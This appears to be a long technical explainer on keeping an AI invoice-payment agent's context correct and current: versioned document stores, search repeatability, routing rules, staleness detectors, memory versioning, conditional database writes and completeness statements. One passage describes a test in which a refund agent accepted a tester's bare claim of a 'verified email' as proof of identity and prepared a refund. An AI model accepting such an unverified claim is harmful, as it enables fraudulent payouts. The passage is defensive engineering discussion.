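1. Every document has a header with its type, tags, status, version number and author. The eight types, such as "glossary", "prompt" and "source", describe what an agent should do with the document and not what it is about.
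2. A document is either a draft or published, and agents receive only published documents. In the "governed" mode, a reviewer other than the author has to approve each version. The default mode skips this and publishes new documents at once, so a company that wants approvals has to switch them on.
3. The agent requests documents with a selector, an expression that combines sets. For example, `#contract + #supplier-114` returns the published documents that carry both tags. Other operators join two sets or subtract one from another.
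4. Each version carries a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text it was calculated from. The hash also covers the previous version's hash:

   chain hash of version n = SHA-256(chain hash of version n − 1, hash of the content, version number, editor, time)

Altering an old version breaks every later link in the chain, which can reveal the change but not prevent it. Each time someone publishes a document, the system records a checkpoint that lists the current version of every published document, so an auditor can reconstruct what the collection contained on the day of a payment. Each time an agent reads a document, the system logs the document, version, checkpoint, author and time.

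For live sources such as the supplier register, the store holds instructions for querying them, and the log records a hash of the result. An auditor with a copy of the register entry could use the hash to check whether the agent saw the same entry, but couldn't recover the account number from the hash alone. The specification includes a way to keep the results themselves, but the software doesn't implement it yet.

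The selector's filters depend on correct tags. If the clerk who files the amendment forgets the supplier's tag, the selector leaves the amendment out every time. Checkpoints also record when a document was published rather than when its terms took effect. Suppose both parties sign the amendment in August, and it lowers the price retroactively from July. The July checkpoint then contains only the €25 price, although €22 is right for a July delivery. The routing table therefore needs each price's effective date, which the company would have to add to the header.

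#### The test with old versions

Sulpovar and colleagues tested the store with 30 questions about facts that had changed between an archived version and the current one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them, and another model graded the answers. The pass rate was 97% with selectors, 93% with keyword search that included the archived versions, and 90% with keyword search that didn't.

These differences amount to one or two questions. Keyword search also did slightly better with the old versions than without them, so the test doesn't show that removing them helps overall. But an old version clearly caused one error. When asked which error format the company's software uses, the model received the archived standard and confidently gave the retired answer. Both keyword searches also missed the guide to serious incidents, a failure unrelated to old versions. On a separate set of ten questions, with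 no outdated documents, keyword search passed 90% and selectors 80%. The selectors' more convincing advantage is lower cost, since they supplied about a third as much text.

The tests also didn't measure whether an agent can turn a question into the right selector, which is a difficult step. Sulpovar has a financial interest in PromptOwl, which builds ContextNest, and the researchers created the document collections themselves.

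### Does the same search return the same documents?

If an auditor asks why the agent paid €10,000, the company should be able to show which documents the agent used. One way is to run the search again, which works only if the search returns the same results each time. Searches of large collections are often approximate, meaning they don't compare the question with every passage. In a common type of index called HNSW, each embedding is linked to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the closest match.

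Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 questions 20 times each on 1,060 synthetic documents. Selectors and keyword search returned the same documents every time, but the approximate search returned varying documents for 80% of the questions. They measured how similar two results were by

overlap = documents in both results ÷ documents in either result

If two searches each return three documents and share two of them, their overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The average overlap was 0.61, and the lowest for any question was 0.21.

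However, the searches used different versions of the index. The researchers rebuilt it after every five runs, adding the documents in a different order, and switched between the versions. They also had the search examine very few candidates. They consider these settings realistic for production systems. The documents came from ten templates, so many were nearly identical, as a company's contracts often are.

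Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result under stricter control in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*. With unchanged data and fixed random seeds, HNSW and the other approximate methods they tested returned identical results in all five runs, even when four computers shared the search. When they added documents and the collection grew by a quarter, about 20% of the original top 50 results dropped out, though the rest kept their order. Changing the embedding model had a larger effect, with any two of three models agreeing on only 43–54% of the top 50.

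The two studies are compatible because approximate search can be repeatable on a fixed index, while rebuilding the index can change what it finds. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) also found that the order in which documents enter an HNSW index affects how well it works. A company therefore shouldn't rely on repeating a search months later to find out what an agent received. Saving the list of documents and versions at the time is easier and works with any kind of search.

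A search can also be repeatable without finding the right documents. A keyword search that misses the amendment today, for example, will miss it again tomorrow.

### When a correct rule receives a wrong signal

Many routing rules depend on a model's output, such as a label for a scanned page, so a correct rule can still send a request to the wrong place if that output is wrong. *From Text to Multimodal Routing*, written by the developers of the vLLM Semantic Router, describes such a case. The router is open-source software that decides which model should handle a request and which safety checks apply. It compares an image's embedding with labels from several fields, and fixed rules then use the result.

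In a test with 11 images, it ranked the wrong field highest for nine. Medical X-rays, for example, scored closer to semiconductors than to medicine. A rule that sends medical images to a protected model would have worked as written and still missed these X-rays. The vLLM developers point out that such a router leaves "a clean, repeatable audit trail for the wrong decision".

The developers first suspected that the image model was too weak, but the same model worked correctly in its original software. For one passport photo, the similarity to the right label was 0.72 in the original version and 0.16 in the router's version. They found three causes in the code around the model. The code combined the parts of the image incorrectly, didn't scale the pixel values as the model required, and resized images differently from the original. With all three corrected, the embeddings of 20 test images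 matched the original almost exactly (a similarity above 0.999). The developers measured this before the corrections had been released.

The invoice agent could fail in the same way. Suppose an image model labels each scanned page, and a rule has the agent look up the quantity received on pages labelled "delivery record". If the model mislabels the supplier's invoice as a delivery record, the agent compares the invoice with itself and finds that the quantities match. The log would show that the agent followed the rule. A developer can catch such faults by keeping a few dozen pages with known labels and running them through the live system after every update.

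### What to do after a failed check

A fixed rule can also choose the response to a failure. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

| Failed check | First response | If the problem remains |
|---|---|---|
| The register entry may have changed since the agent read it | Read it again | Stop |
| The warehouse hasn't recorded the delivery | Wait a day and read again | Ask the warehouse |
| The scanned total differs from the expected amount | Reread the image | Hold the payment and ask for a corrected invoice |
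| Two approved documents give different prices for the same date | Ask the contract's owner | Escalate |
| The invoice and the register show different bank accounts | Stop | Escalate, and contact the supplier using the details in the register |
| No rule fits | Escalate | Hold the payment |

The responses depend on whether more information could resolve the problem. Reading the register again can fix an outdated entry, but it cannot settle a conflict between two approved prices. The last column also prevents the agent from repeating the same step forever.

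SAGE, a system built to run scientific experiments and recover when they fail, gives some evidence for this approach (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026, *One Reflection Is Not Enough*). One model proposes three to five explanations for a failure, and a second, sceptical model scores how serious each is. A fixed table then maps the type and severity of the top explanation to a response, which can be a small repair, a change of method, a redesign of the experiment or a new hypothesis. After two new hypotheses, the system must report its best result, or abstain if it has none.

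SAGE obtained usable measurements on 11 of 12 topics, compared with 5 of 12 for a version in which a model reflected freely on what went wrong. On the remaining topic, SAGE abstained, while the free-reflection version wrote a paper with unsupported claims. The comparison doesn't show how much the fixed table contributed, because the two versions also differed in their diagnosis, and two of the free-reflection version's failures had unrelated technical causes.

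Ma and colleagues also had to correct a flaw in their rules. With a table based only on severity, the system would abandon a hypothesis when an experiment had worked but found a small effect, so they added a check in which another model judges whether the results are valid. If it is at least 60% confident that they are, the system refines the experiment and keeps the hypothesis. An accounts department should expect similar gaps, for example when an invoice fails the price check because the supplier charged too little.

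### Combining a model with fixed rules

The main advantage of a fixed rule is that people can test it before use and check afterwards that the agent followed it. The main disadvantage is that if the rule is wrong for one kind of case, the agent gets every such case wrong. Suppose a language model picks the wrong price source for 2% of invoices at random. Out of 1,000 invoices, about 20 are wrong, scattered over many suppliers. If a rule instead always takes the price from the original contract, and 2% of invoices fall under amended contracts, about 20 are still wrong, but they come from the same few suppliers every month.

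The rule's errors are easier to repair, because once somebody notices one, a list of amended contracts identifies the others and one change fixes them all. But they may be harder to notice, because the rule gives the same price every time it runs. A language model run twice will sometimes give different answers, which shows that something is uncertain.

Rules also fail on requests nobody foresaw. A supplier might send a credit note, which looks like an invoice but means the supplier owes the company money. The row "no rule fits" is a sensible default, but it works only if the system detects that nothing fits. IBM's "Show me" requests, for example, often matched the wrong rule.

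Most practical systems therefore use a model to interpret the request and a rule to determine which actions it can trigger. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui explains why Salesforce adopted this design. An engineer testing an early refund agent typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. In the later design, a model conducts the conversation, but the refund step stays locked until a separate function confirms the customer's identity. Small models with 8 to 32 billion parameters route each request to a specialised agent, often in about 50 milliseconds. Mui gives no error rates for either design.

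Siddharth and colleagues recommend keeping rules only for patterns that are almost never wrong and leaving everything else to the model, with or without the rule's result as a hint. That is good advice for interpreting requests, but for permissions the rule should override the model. A mistaken payment may be impossible to recover, which is worse than the delay caused by a mistaken refusal.

The model can still misclassify an email. If it labels an email about new bank details as a routine query, the rule for changes of bank details never applies. The developer can make this error less harmful by building the rule into the payment tool. The tool would accept only a supplier number and an amount, and look up the account in the register. The model then couldn't send money to an account outside the register, however it interpreted the email.

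## How can a system tell that its context has gone out of date?

In the earlier example of drift, a buyer corrected the purchase order from €25 to €24 after the agent had read it. To avoid paying the old price, the system has to read the order again or receive a notice of the change.

### Four kinds of drift

The corrected order shows drift in a document or record, but tools can drift too. For example, an update to the currency converter that the agent uses for foreign invoices might make it return the market rate instead of the rate the company's bank charges. The tool's name and description would stay the same, but the amounts would be wrong.

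The statistics of the incoming data can also change. When a large supplier adopts a new invoice layout, each invoice may still be correct, but the program that reads the totals may make more mistakes than it did in testing.

Finally, the world can change between a decision and the action. The agent might decide on Monday, using up-to-date context, to pay on Friday, but the warehouse might send half of the filters back on Wednesday. An O'Reilly article describes this as a common fault in business agents, which receive a snapshot and act on it after stock or prices have changed.

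### What each detector misses

| Detector | How it works | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp or expiry time | Treats an item as out of date once it reaches a set age | Any change before that age |
| Version number or hash | Compares the stored version with the source's current one | Changes recorded elsewhere, such as a new amendment in a separate file |
| Change notice | The source, or a program watching it, reports each change | Changes made by a route that nobody watches |
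| Repeated probe | Asks the same question again and compares the answers | Changes that affect only questions it didn't ask |
| Distribution test | Compares statistics of recent data with those of older data | A change to a single record |

Expiry is the only one of these methods that never contacts the source, so it uses few resources but discards many items that haven't changed. A hash identifies the exact text it covers. ContextNest's version history, for example, can show which version of a contract the agent read, but the system still has to compare that version with the current one before it pays.

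A distribution test is a good way to detect the new invoice layout. Suppose 2% of scanned totals normally fail the arithmetic check, and 9 of the last 100 failed. If the true rate were still 2%, nine or more failures would occur by chance about once in 5,000 such batches, so something has probably changed. The test doesn't show which totals are wrong, and it would never detect one corrected order among thousands.

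### Repairing the context when a source changes

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define staleness formally. Let oᵢ be the observation that the agent got by reading a resource R at step i, and let Cⱼ be the context at a later step j. Then

stale(oᵢ, j) ⟺ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

An observation is stale if it is still in the context and reading the same resource again would give a different result. Any difference counts, so adding a phone number to the order makes the old observation stale even if the price is the same. But a new amendment doesn't make the agent's copy of the original contract stale, because the contract's own text hasn't changed.

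Their system, Concord, keeps observations up to date in three steps:

1. **Register.** When a tool result enters the context, Concord records its source, its version and the part of the source that it covers. It also keeps an index from each source to every observation that depends on it.
2. **Invalidate.** When a source changes, Concord looks up the affected observations. For files, it marks an observation as stale only if the edit overlaps with the lines that the agent read.
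3. **Reconcile.** If the edit is small, Concord replaces the old text in the context with the new text. If it is large, Concord removes the observation and makes the agent read the source again.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 40 questions from HotpotQA. They altered a key fact in a file, let the agent read it, then immediately restored the original. The agent could answer correctly only if it stopped relying on what it had read. They compared Concord with two simpler methods, one that told the agent which file had changed and one that made it look at the changes before answering.

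| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 of 40 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert that a file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Required look at the changes | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The alert failed mainly because the agent often didn't act on it. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after an alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. Concord doesn't depend on the model choosing to reread, and it used 46% fewer tokens than requiring the agent to look at the changes.

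The perfect score comes from a narrow test in which every change was an edit to a local file, made with the one editing tool that Concord monitored. The prototype would miss an edit made with any other program. For a database or a remote service, the developer would have to write a new watcher, and one that polls the source at intervals can miss a change that someone quickly reverses.

Concord also doesn't correct conclusions that the agent has already drawn. If the agent read a price of €25 and noted "total due: €10,000", Concord would update the price but leave the total unchanged. A payments system should therefore recalculate the total in code just before it pays.

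### How often to refresh a copy

Many agents read from a copy of a company's data, such as a nightly export or a search index. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) studies how such copies go out of date. It simulates a company's software licences, users, prices and contracts day by day and records every change in a ledger. An agent then answers 180 questions from the copy. A wrong answer counts as a freshness error if it was right when the system last refreshed the data, and as a reasoning error if it was already wrong then.

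In one setup, the system refreshed user and licence data daily, prices weekly and contract terms monthly. In the other, it never refreshed its copy of the data.

| | Copy built 1 day ago | Copy built 28 days ago |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | 7 freshness errors | 4 |
| No refresh | 7 | 45 |

With scheduled refresh, the age of the original copy made little difference, because each item was only as old as its last refresh. Overall accuracy at 28 days was 65% with refresh and 37% without it. Singh and colleagues used one model and synthetic data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real companies.

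The errors depended on both the refresh interval and how often the data changed. With scheduled refresh, all four errors at 28 days involved prices. Contract terms were 29 days old but caused no errors, because they rarely changed. A simple estimate shows why. If a fact changes λ times a day on average and the system refreshes it every T days, then for small λT

share of time the copy is out of date ≈ λT ÷ 2

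A stored price that changes every 100 days on average and is refreshed weekly is out of date about 3.5% of the time. A stored contract term that changes every 1,000 days and is refreshed monthly is out of date about 1.5% of the time, even though the copy is usually older. An accounts department can estimate these rates from its own change logs. It should also consider how much harm an error would do, since a bank account may change less often than a price but do more harm when it is wrong.

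Singh and colleagues also warn against measuring staleness by counting expired items. The count was zero in both setups because one refreshed every item before it expired and the other never checked. Logging when each item was last refreshed avoids this problem.

### Old versions in an agent's memory

An agent that keeps notes will eventually have several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) collected 892 facts from Wikidata that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for, and gave every version to a memory system. For the 468 facts in the test set, a similarity search for the current value ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. This is to be expected, because "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" match a question about Sagan's team almost equally well.

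Sorting the top results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But the old version usually remained among the five results that the system passed to the answering model, and without dates the model couldn't identify the newer one. After the sorting, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 56% to 33%, while GLM-4.6's rose from 61% to 68%. Showing the year next to each statement raised both models' accuracy to about 96%, even without sorting. These results are a good reason for developers to store a date with every note and show it to the model.

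A system can also overwrite the old version of a fact when a new one arrives. Both models then answered about 97–98% of questions correctly without seeing any dates. However, the system has to recognise that the two statements are about the same fact. When later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", a system that matched full names ranked the current version first for only 17% of questions, down from 97%. The same failure could occur in a payments office if one statement says "the standard filters" and another gives the part number. Overwriting also deletes the old price, which the office still needs for late invoices.

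Some commercial memory products detect outdated facts but do not use the result. Graphiti marks old facts as invalid when new ones arrive, but Murshed found that its default search ignores these marks. On a sample of 150 facts, the default search returned the current version first 35% of the time. This rose to 83% when Murshed ranked the valid facts first.

#### Notes that carry their own test

These methods require the new version to reach the memory. If a buyer corrects the order and nobody tells the agent, its memory contains only the old price. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, address this by storing a "derivation certificate" with each note. The certificate is a list of read-only queries f₁ to fᵣ with the results v₁ to vᵣ that they gave when the agent wrote the note. Before reusing the note, the system runs the queries again and accepts it only if

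fⱼ(current data) = vⱼ for every j

The certificate for the note "supplier 114 charges €22 a filter" might check that the contract has exactly one amendment and that the hash of the amendment's text hasn't changed. These checks take two database calls and no language model.

Ren and Zhang tested this on 700 tasks in simulated apps for payments, messages, music and notes. An agent based on Qwen3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model, did each task six times, and the researchers changed the relevant data without notifying it after the third attempt. The table shows its results for the last three attempts.

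| | Success, data unchanged | Success, data changed | Actions on the wrong target, data changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory | 83.4% | 18.4% | 143 of 849 |
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 1 |
| Memory with certificates | 80.7% | 70.6% | 1 |

A typical wrong action was a payment to a phone number's previous owner. Certificates and having no memory both prevented nearly all of these errors. The advantage of certificates over no memory is mainly cost, which was 26% lower per successful task after the change. Certificates also never rejected a valid note in 3,271 checks where only unrelated data had changed.

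In a separate test with changes at irregular times, Ren and Zhang compared an extended version of the method against expiry times. After the changes, the agent succeeded 89% of the time with certificates and 70% with the best expiry setting. The extended version also showed the model what had changed, so the certificates may not account for the whole difference.

A certificate covers only the data that its queries read. To save time, the certificate for "the user's most played song" checked the list of songs but the play counts of only the top three. When Ren and Zhang raised the count of a lower-ranked song until it came first, such certificates missed the change in all 18 cases. Checking every item caught all 18 but took an average of 28 calls instead of 9. A certificate for the filter price would similarly miss an added amendment if it checked the first amendment's text but not the number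 of amendments.

Someone also has to write the queries. Ren and Zhang wrote them by hand for the 700 tasks and had the model write them for 87 unfamiliar tasks, where it produced usable certificates for 54. When the data changed, the certificates rejected 34 of the 37 notes that were no longer valid.

### When a tool changes its answers

A tool can change while the company's data stays the same. To detect this, *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends a tool up to 512 valid inputs when the company first approves it and stores the answers, ignoring fields such as timestamps that differ every time. Later it sends a random selection of the same inputs, measures how far the new answers differ from the stored ones, and blocks the tool if the difference exceeds a threshold.

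They applied the same method to 59 real tools on 16 public MCP servers and repeated the probes for eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers although the servers' version numbers stayed the same:

- Three weather tools returned new readings, as they should.
- A tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation drifted gradually, until its answers bore no resemblance to the originals after 55 days.
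- Three tools changed the wording of their error messages after a reinstallation. The servers' own versions were fixed, but a library they depended on was not.

This shows that a tool's behaviour can change even when its version is pinned, though it isn't evidence of malice. The weather tools also show that probes work best on questions with stable answers. For example, a developer could test a currency converter by asking for the rate on a past date.

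If a change affects a fraction φ of all inputs, the chance that at least one of m random probes reveals it is

1 − (1 − φ)^m

If the converter goes wrong for 5% of inputs, 32 probes have an 81% chance of including at least one of those inputs. In practice, detection also depends on the threshold. The researchers applied a fixed threshold with up to 32 probes to the final readings and found that it would have blocked only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it let through had only one stored probe each.

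ProbeID was also tested with an agent on 16 tasks, after some tools were replaced with versions that had the same descriptions but returned wrong values. Without ProbeID, 93 of 1,476 checkable calls returned a wrong value, affecting 15 of the tasks. With ProbeID, 20 of 1,159 did, affecting 9 tasks. The remaining errors came from two tools whose probes never triggered the fault. One of these tools worked on stored data that the probes hadn't created, so its probes only got an error message. The benchmark's measure of task success was 100% in every case, so it would not have revealed any of these errors.

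A full check with the probes takes up to 512 calls, and several minutes if the tool is slow. If the tool changes data, the developer must run the probes in a test environment so that testing a payment tool, for example, doesn't make real payments.

### The freshness ceiling

Even if every item is up to date when the agent decides, some may change before it acts. Suppose a fact changes at a constant average rate of λ per hour. To find the chance that it survives for t hours, divide the time into n short steps. The chance of a change in each step is about λt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is

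(1 − λt/n)^n → e^(−λt) as n grows

If a fact changes once every 50 hours on average (a rate of 0.02 per hour), the probability that it still holds after 24 hours is e^(−0.48), or about 62%.

Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, use this to show the limits of fresh evidence. The time from the last check of a fact to the action has two parts: the age a of the evidence when the agent decides, and the gap g between decision and action. Therefore

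P(fact holds at action) = e^(−λa) × e^(−λg) ≤ e^(−λg)

Fresher evidence reduces *a* and raises the first factor, which can't exceed 1, so the probability can't exceed the second factor, the "freshness ceiling". In the example, six-hour-old evidence gives a probability of 55%, and perfectly fresh evidence gives 62%. Only a shorter gap or news that arrives after the decision can raise the probability above 62%.

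If a decision depends on several facts that change independently, their rates of change add up. With five facts that each change once in 1,000 hours on average, the chance that all of them are still true after a 24-hour gap is e^(−0.12), or 89%, compared with 98% for one fact. Slow-changing facts are more likely to remain true. If a supplier changes banks every two years on average, the chance of a change during a one-day gap is about 0.14%, but that still affects about 14 in 10,000 payments.

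Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that the constant rate is the weakest assumption. Prices often change on the first of the month, so a gap from 30 June to 1 July is riskier than one in the middle of June. Some changes, such as a price cut that an amendment sets for July, also aren't random, and the agent can know about them in advance.

### Sending later news to earlier decisions

Merimi and colleagues propose a decision ledger so that an agent can use news that arrives between its decision and the action. When the agent decides, it records its choice, the alternatives, the evidence, the time of the action and the last moment at which it can change the choice. It also stores background facts and writes three to eight watch conditions, which describe events that would make the choice wrong. For a payment due on Friday, the conditions might be "a new amendment to the filter contract", "a return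 of filters from this delivery" and "a change to the supplier's entry in the register".

A search program compares each new notice with the open decisions and attaches it to the three that match best. At the deadline, the model reads the attached notices and keeps or changes its choice. If none arrived, the system keeps the choice without calling the model again.

The overall accuracy of such a system is

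A = (1 − π)K + π[ρS + (1 − ρ)L]

where

- π is the share of decisions that should change
- K is the chance that the model keeps a decision that should stand
- ρ is the chance that the decisive notice reaches a decision that should change
- S is the chance that the model changes such a decision when the notice arrives
- L is the chance that it changes such a decision when the notice doesn't arrive

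Suppose 10% of payments should change, and the model keeps 95% of the others (K = 95%). Suppose also that 80% of the decisive notices arrive, and that the model changes a payment that should change only if its notice arrives, and always does so then. Accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 93.5%. Delivering every notice would add 2 percentage points, while raising K to 98% would add 2.7. When few decisions should change, needless changes can therefore affect accuracy as much as missed notices do, although a delayed payment usually costs less than a wrong one.

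The main test used 128 fictional decisions, half of which should change. In one, the model chose a restaurant in the Bellhaven district for dinner. A later notice announced a power cut at the Gorran substation, which supplies that district, but mentioned neither the district nor the restaurant. The test also included notices that shared a name with a decision's background facts but were irrelevant to the decision.

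| What the search compares with each notice | Decisive notices delivered | Misleading notices delivered, of 96 | Accuracy: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no news delivered) | 0% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Name of the chosen option | 25% | 0 | 63% | 57% | 52% |
| Text of the decision | 62% | 17 | 79% | 60% | 55% |
| Text and all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93% | 62% | 55% |
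| Text and watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91% | 64% | 62% |
| Every notice goes to every open decision | 100% | 96 | 91% | 56% | 56% |

The first row is 50% by design, because half of the decisions should change and no news arrived. Claude's accuracy depended mostly on whether the decisive notice arrived, and it differed by only two decisions between watch conditions and all background facts. The weaker models did best with watch conditions, which delivered far fewer misleading notices than the background facts did.

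The weaker models mainly struggled with timing. When a notice described a problem that would end before the planned activity began, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B still abandoned the choice every time, while Claude always kept it. In another test, a simple rule that discarded notices about problems starting after the activity raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85% to 92%, although with 75 decisions this could be chance. A payments system should likewise compare effective dates in code.

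The ledger can only match news to dependencies that the agent recorded. If the agent didn't know that the supplier was about to merge with another company, the ledger might never match a notice under the other company's name to the payment. The test notices were also short and clearly worded, so real news would be harder to match.

### Checking at the moment of writing

For facts in a database, a system can completely close the gap between checking a fact and acting on it. Rereading the record just before writing is not enough, because it leaves a short interval in which someone else can change the record. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents that read or validate something in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming that nothing has changed in between.

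A conditional update removes the interval by making the check part of the write. For the corrected order, the command could be

`UPDATE orders SET payment = 'released' WHERE id = 4471 AND unit_price = 25 AND payment = 'none'`

The database tests the conditions and changes the record in one indivisible operation. If the price is now €24, no record matches, so nothing changes. The agent then learns that it has to decide again.

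In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on sixteen kinds of operation in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They changed the data at the worst possible moment, and only some of the changes made the operation unsafe. With a separate check before the write, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. That figure depends on the mix of cases in the test and doesn't measure how often such collisions occur in practice. With the check inside the write, no unsafe writes occurred in 3,520 attempts for each type of condition.

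| Condition for the write | Harmless changes that blocked it |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the database has changed | 100% |
| This record's version number is the same | 80% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% |

The third condition is the most useful, because a new phone number in the order won't stop the payment, but the developer has to list the right facts. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and all five got through. A version number is safer when nobody is sure which facts matter.

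The system should record the version number itself rather than rely on the model to repeat it. When the model supplied the number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 44% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had been given. If it writes 18 instead of 17, and a harmful change has just moved the record to version 18, the check passes even though the proposal was based on version 17.

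The same approach works for files. STORM, the system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), gives each file a version counter and rejects a write if any file the agent relied on has changed. It then returns the current text and a list of the changes, so the agent can revise its plan without rereading everything.

#### Facts outside the database

A conditional update works because the database controls both the facts and the write. If the bank account is in a different record from the order, a condition on the order alone won't protect the account. The developer needs a transaction that covers both records, for example by locking them until the write is complete, which is possible if both are in the same database.

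A database can't guarantee that facts outside its control will stay true while an agent acts on them. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice after the database shows that 400 filters were received. The database can't stop the supplier from closing its bank account or a forklift from damaging the filters while the payment goes through. If the warehouse has sent some filters back but nobody has recorded the return, the database will still show 400 received. The bank makes the transfer, so recording the payment and sending the money are separate operations. A unique payment number that the bank accepts only once can prevent a double payment, but it can't confirm that the invoice is still due.

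For these facts, the system can only shorten the gap between the check and the action or make the action reversible. If a fact changes at a rate of 0.02 times per hour, a check one minute before the action leaves a 0.03% chance that the fact has changed, compared with 38% for a check a day before. If the bank lets the company cancel a transfer until the evening, the agent can also keep the decision open in its ledger until then.

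## Can a system prove that no needed source is missing?

Almost every check so far has failed to catch the missing amendment. A short argument shows that no check of the context alone can reliably catch it.

Suppose the contract sets a price of €25 a filter. In world A, nobody has ever amended it. In world B, the archive also holds an amendment that lowered the price to €22 from July, but the agent's search doesn't return it. The company owes €10,000 in world A and €8,800 in world B, but in both worlds the agent's context contains the same contract, purchase order, delivery record, invoice and register entry.

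Let V be any checker that reads a context and returns "complete" or "incomplete". Then

context in A = context in B, so V(context in A) = V(context in B)

If V returns "complete", it is wrong in world B, and if it returns "incomplete", it is wrong in world A. This is true however V works, whether it is a fixed rule, the best language model or a careful auditor.

Randomness doesn't help. If V returns "complete" with probability p, it is wrong with probability p in world B and 1 − p in world A. These add up to 1, so V is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. A checker that can also return "can't tell" could avoid ever being wrong, but only by returning it for every contract that nobody has amended.

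The agent can search again, and a second search may find the amendment. If it doesn't, the agent's context is still identical in the two worlds, so the same argument applies to the combined results. One can also estimate how often searches miss something. If one contract in 50 has an amendment that the search misses, "complete" is the right verdict 98% of the time, but the estimate doesn't show which contract is the exception.

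A proof therefore needs a fact that distinguishes the two worlds, such as a reliable statement that the contract has no amendments.

### Open and closed worlds

Database researchers have long had to decide what a missing record means. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, survey this work. They compare the actual database K with an ideal database Kⁱ, which contains every true record of the kind in question. If σ is a condition that selects records, such as "amendments to the filter contract", then

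K is complete for σ if σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)

recall of K for σ = |σ(K)| ÷ |σ(Kⁱ)|

Since nobody has the ideal database, anyone who reads the real one has to make an assumption about what it lacks. Suppose the company keeps a table of amendments, and it lists none for the filter contract. Whether the agent can conclude that there are none depends on the assumption:

| Assumption | Meaning of a missing record | Is there an amendment? |
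|---|---|---|
| Closed world | The fact is false | No |
| Open world | The fact may be true or false | Unknown |
| Partial closed world | The fact is false in the parts of the database that are known to be complete, and unknown elsewhere | No, if the table is known to be complete for this contract |

Under the open-world assumption, a missing record never justifies the answer "no", so the agent could never establish that €25 still applies and could never pay. The closed-world assumption allows the payment, even if a clerk forgot to file the amendment. An agent that pays because its search returned no amendment is making the closed-world assumption, whether or not its developer intended it.

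The closed-world assumption is reasonable when a fact only becomes true once someone records it. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of students, who must formally sign up to become students. A company could create the same situation by agreeing with its suppliers that an amendment takes effect only once it is in a shared register. If that agreement is enforceable, an amendment missing from the register doesn't change the price.

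A common shortcut, the partial completeness assumption, treats a database that has at least one value for a property as having all of them. This works well for a person's place of birth but badly for prices. After finding €25 in the contract, the agent would conclude that no other price exists.

### A completeness statement for the amendments

A completeness statement declares that a database contains every true record that meets a condition. For example, the legal department could state that its table contains every signed amendment to supplier 114's filter contract. In the survey's notation, the condition is

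σ = ⟨filter contract, amended by, *⟩

where the asterisk stands for any amendment, and the statement asserts that σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ).

Suppose the filters arrived on 10 July and the agent is due to pay on 20 July:

| Amendments in the table | Completeness statement | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One, setting €22 from 1 July | Covers everything up to 20 July | The company owes €8,800 |
| None | Covers everything up to 20 July | The company owes €10,000 |
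| None | Covers everything up to 30 June | Unknown, because someone may have signed an amendment in July |
| None | No statement | Unknown |

The second row provides the proof that the context alone couldn't. World B can't have both an empty table and a true completeness statement, so an agent that has both must be in world A. The proof depends on the legal department being right. If a clerk forgot to enter the amendment, the statement is false and the agent overpays. Still, the company relies on one department keeping one table complete, which is easier to audit than a search of the whole archive.

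Such statements already exist in public databases. Razniewski and colleagues show one from IMDb about a film's cast list, and an OpenStreetMap page where contributors record how fully they have mapped each district of a city.

A statement is meaningful only if its condition is well defined. The survey's counterexample is Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it isn't clear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count. "Every signed amendment" is well defined, but an agent needs something closer to "every document that could change the price". That condition is not well defined, because it might include an email in which a buyer accepted a discount. A company therefore has to decide which kinds of document can change a price and get a statement for each kind.

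#### Combining several tables

To find the price, the agent has to look up which contract covers the order and then which amendments apply to that contract. The result is certain to be complete only if the contract table and the amendment table are both complete for the records the agent uses. The wording of a completeness statement also matters. Suppose the legal department declares its table complete for "all amendments to supplier 114's contracts". If this means only the contracts in the company's database, the statement doesn't cover amendments to a contract that nobody entered.

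Software can work out whether a query's result is complete. According to Razniewski and colleagues, some methods deduce this from a set of conditions, while others attach completeness information to the tables and carry it through each step of the query. The check can take as much computation as answering the query, or more, but that should be manageable for the handful of tables behind an invoice.

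#### Counting the records

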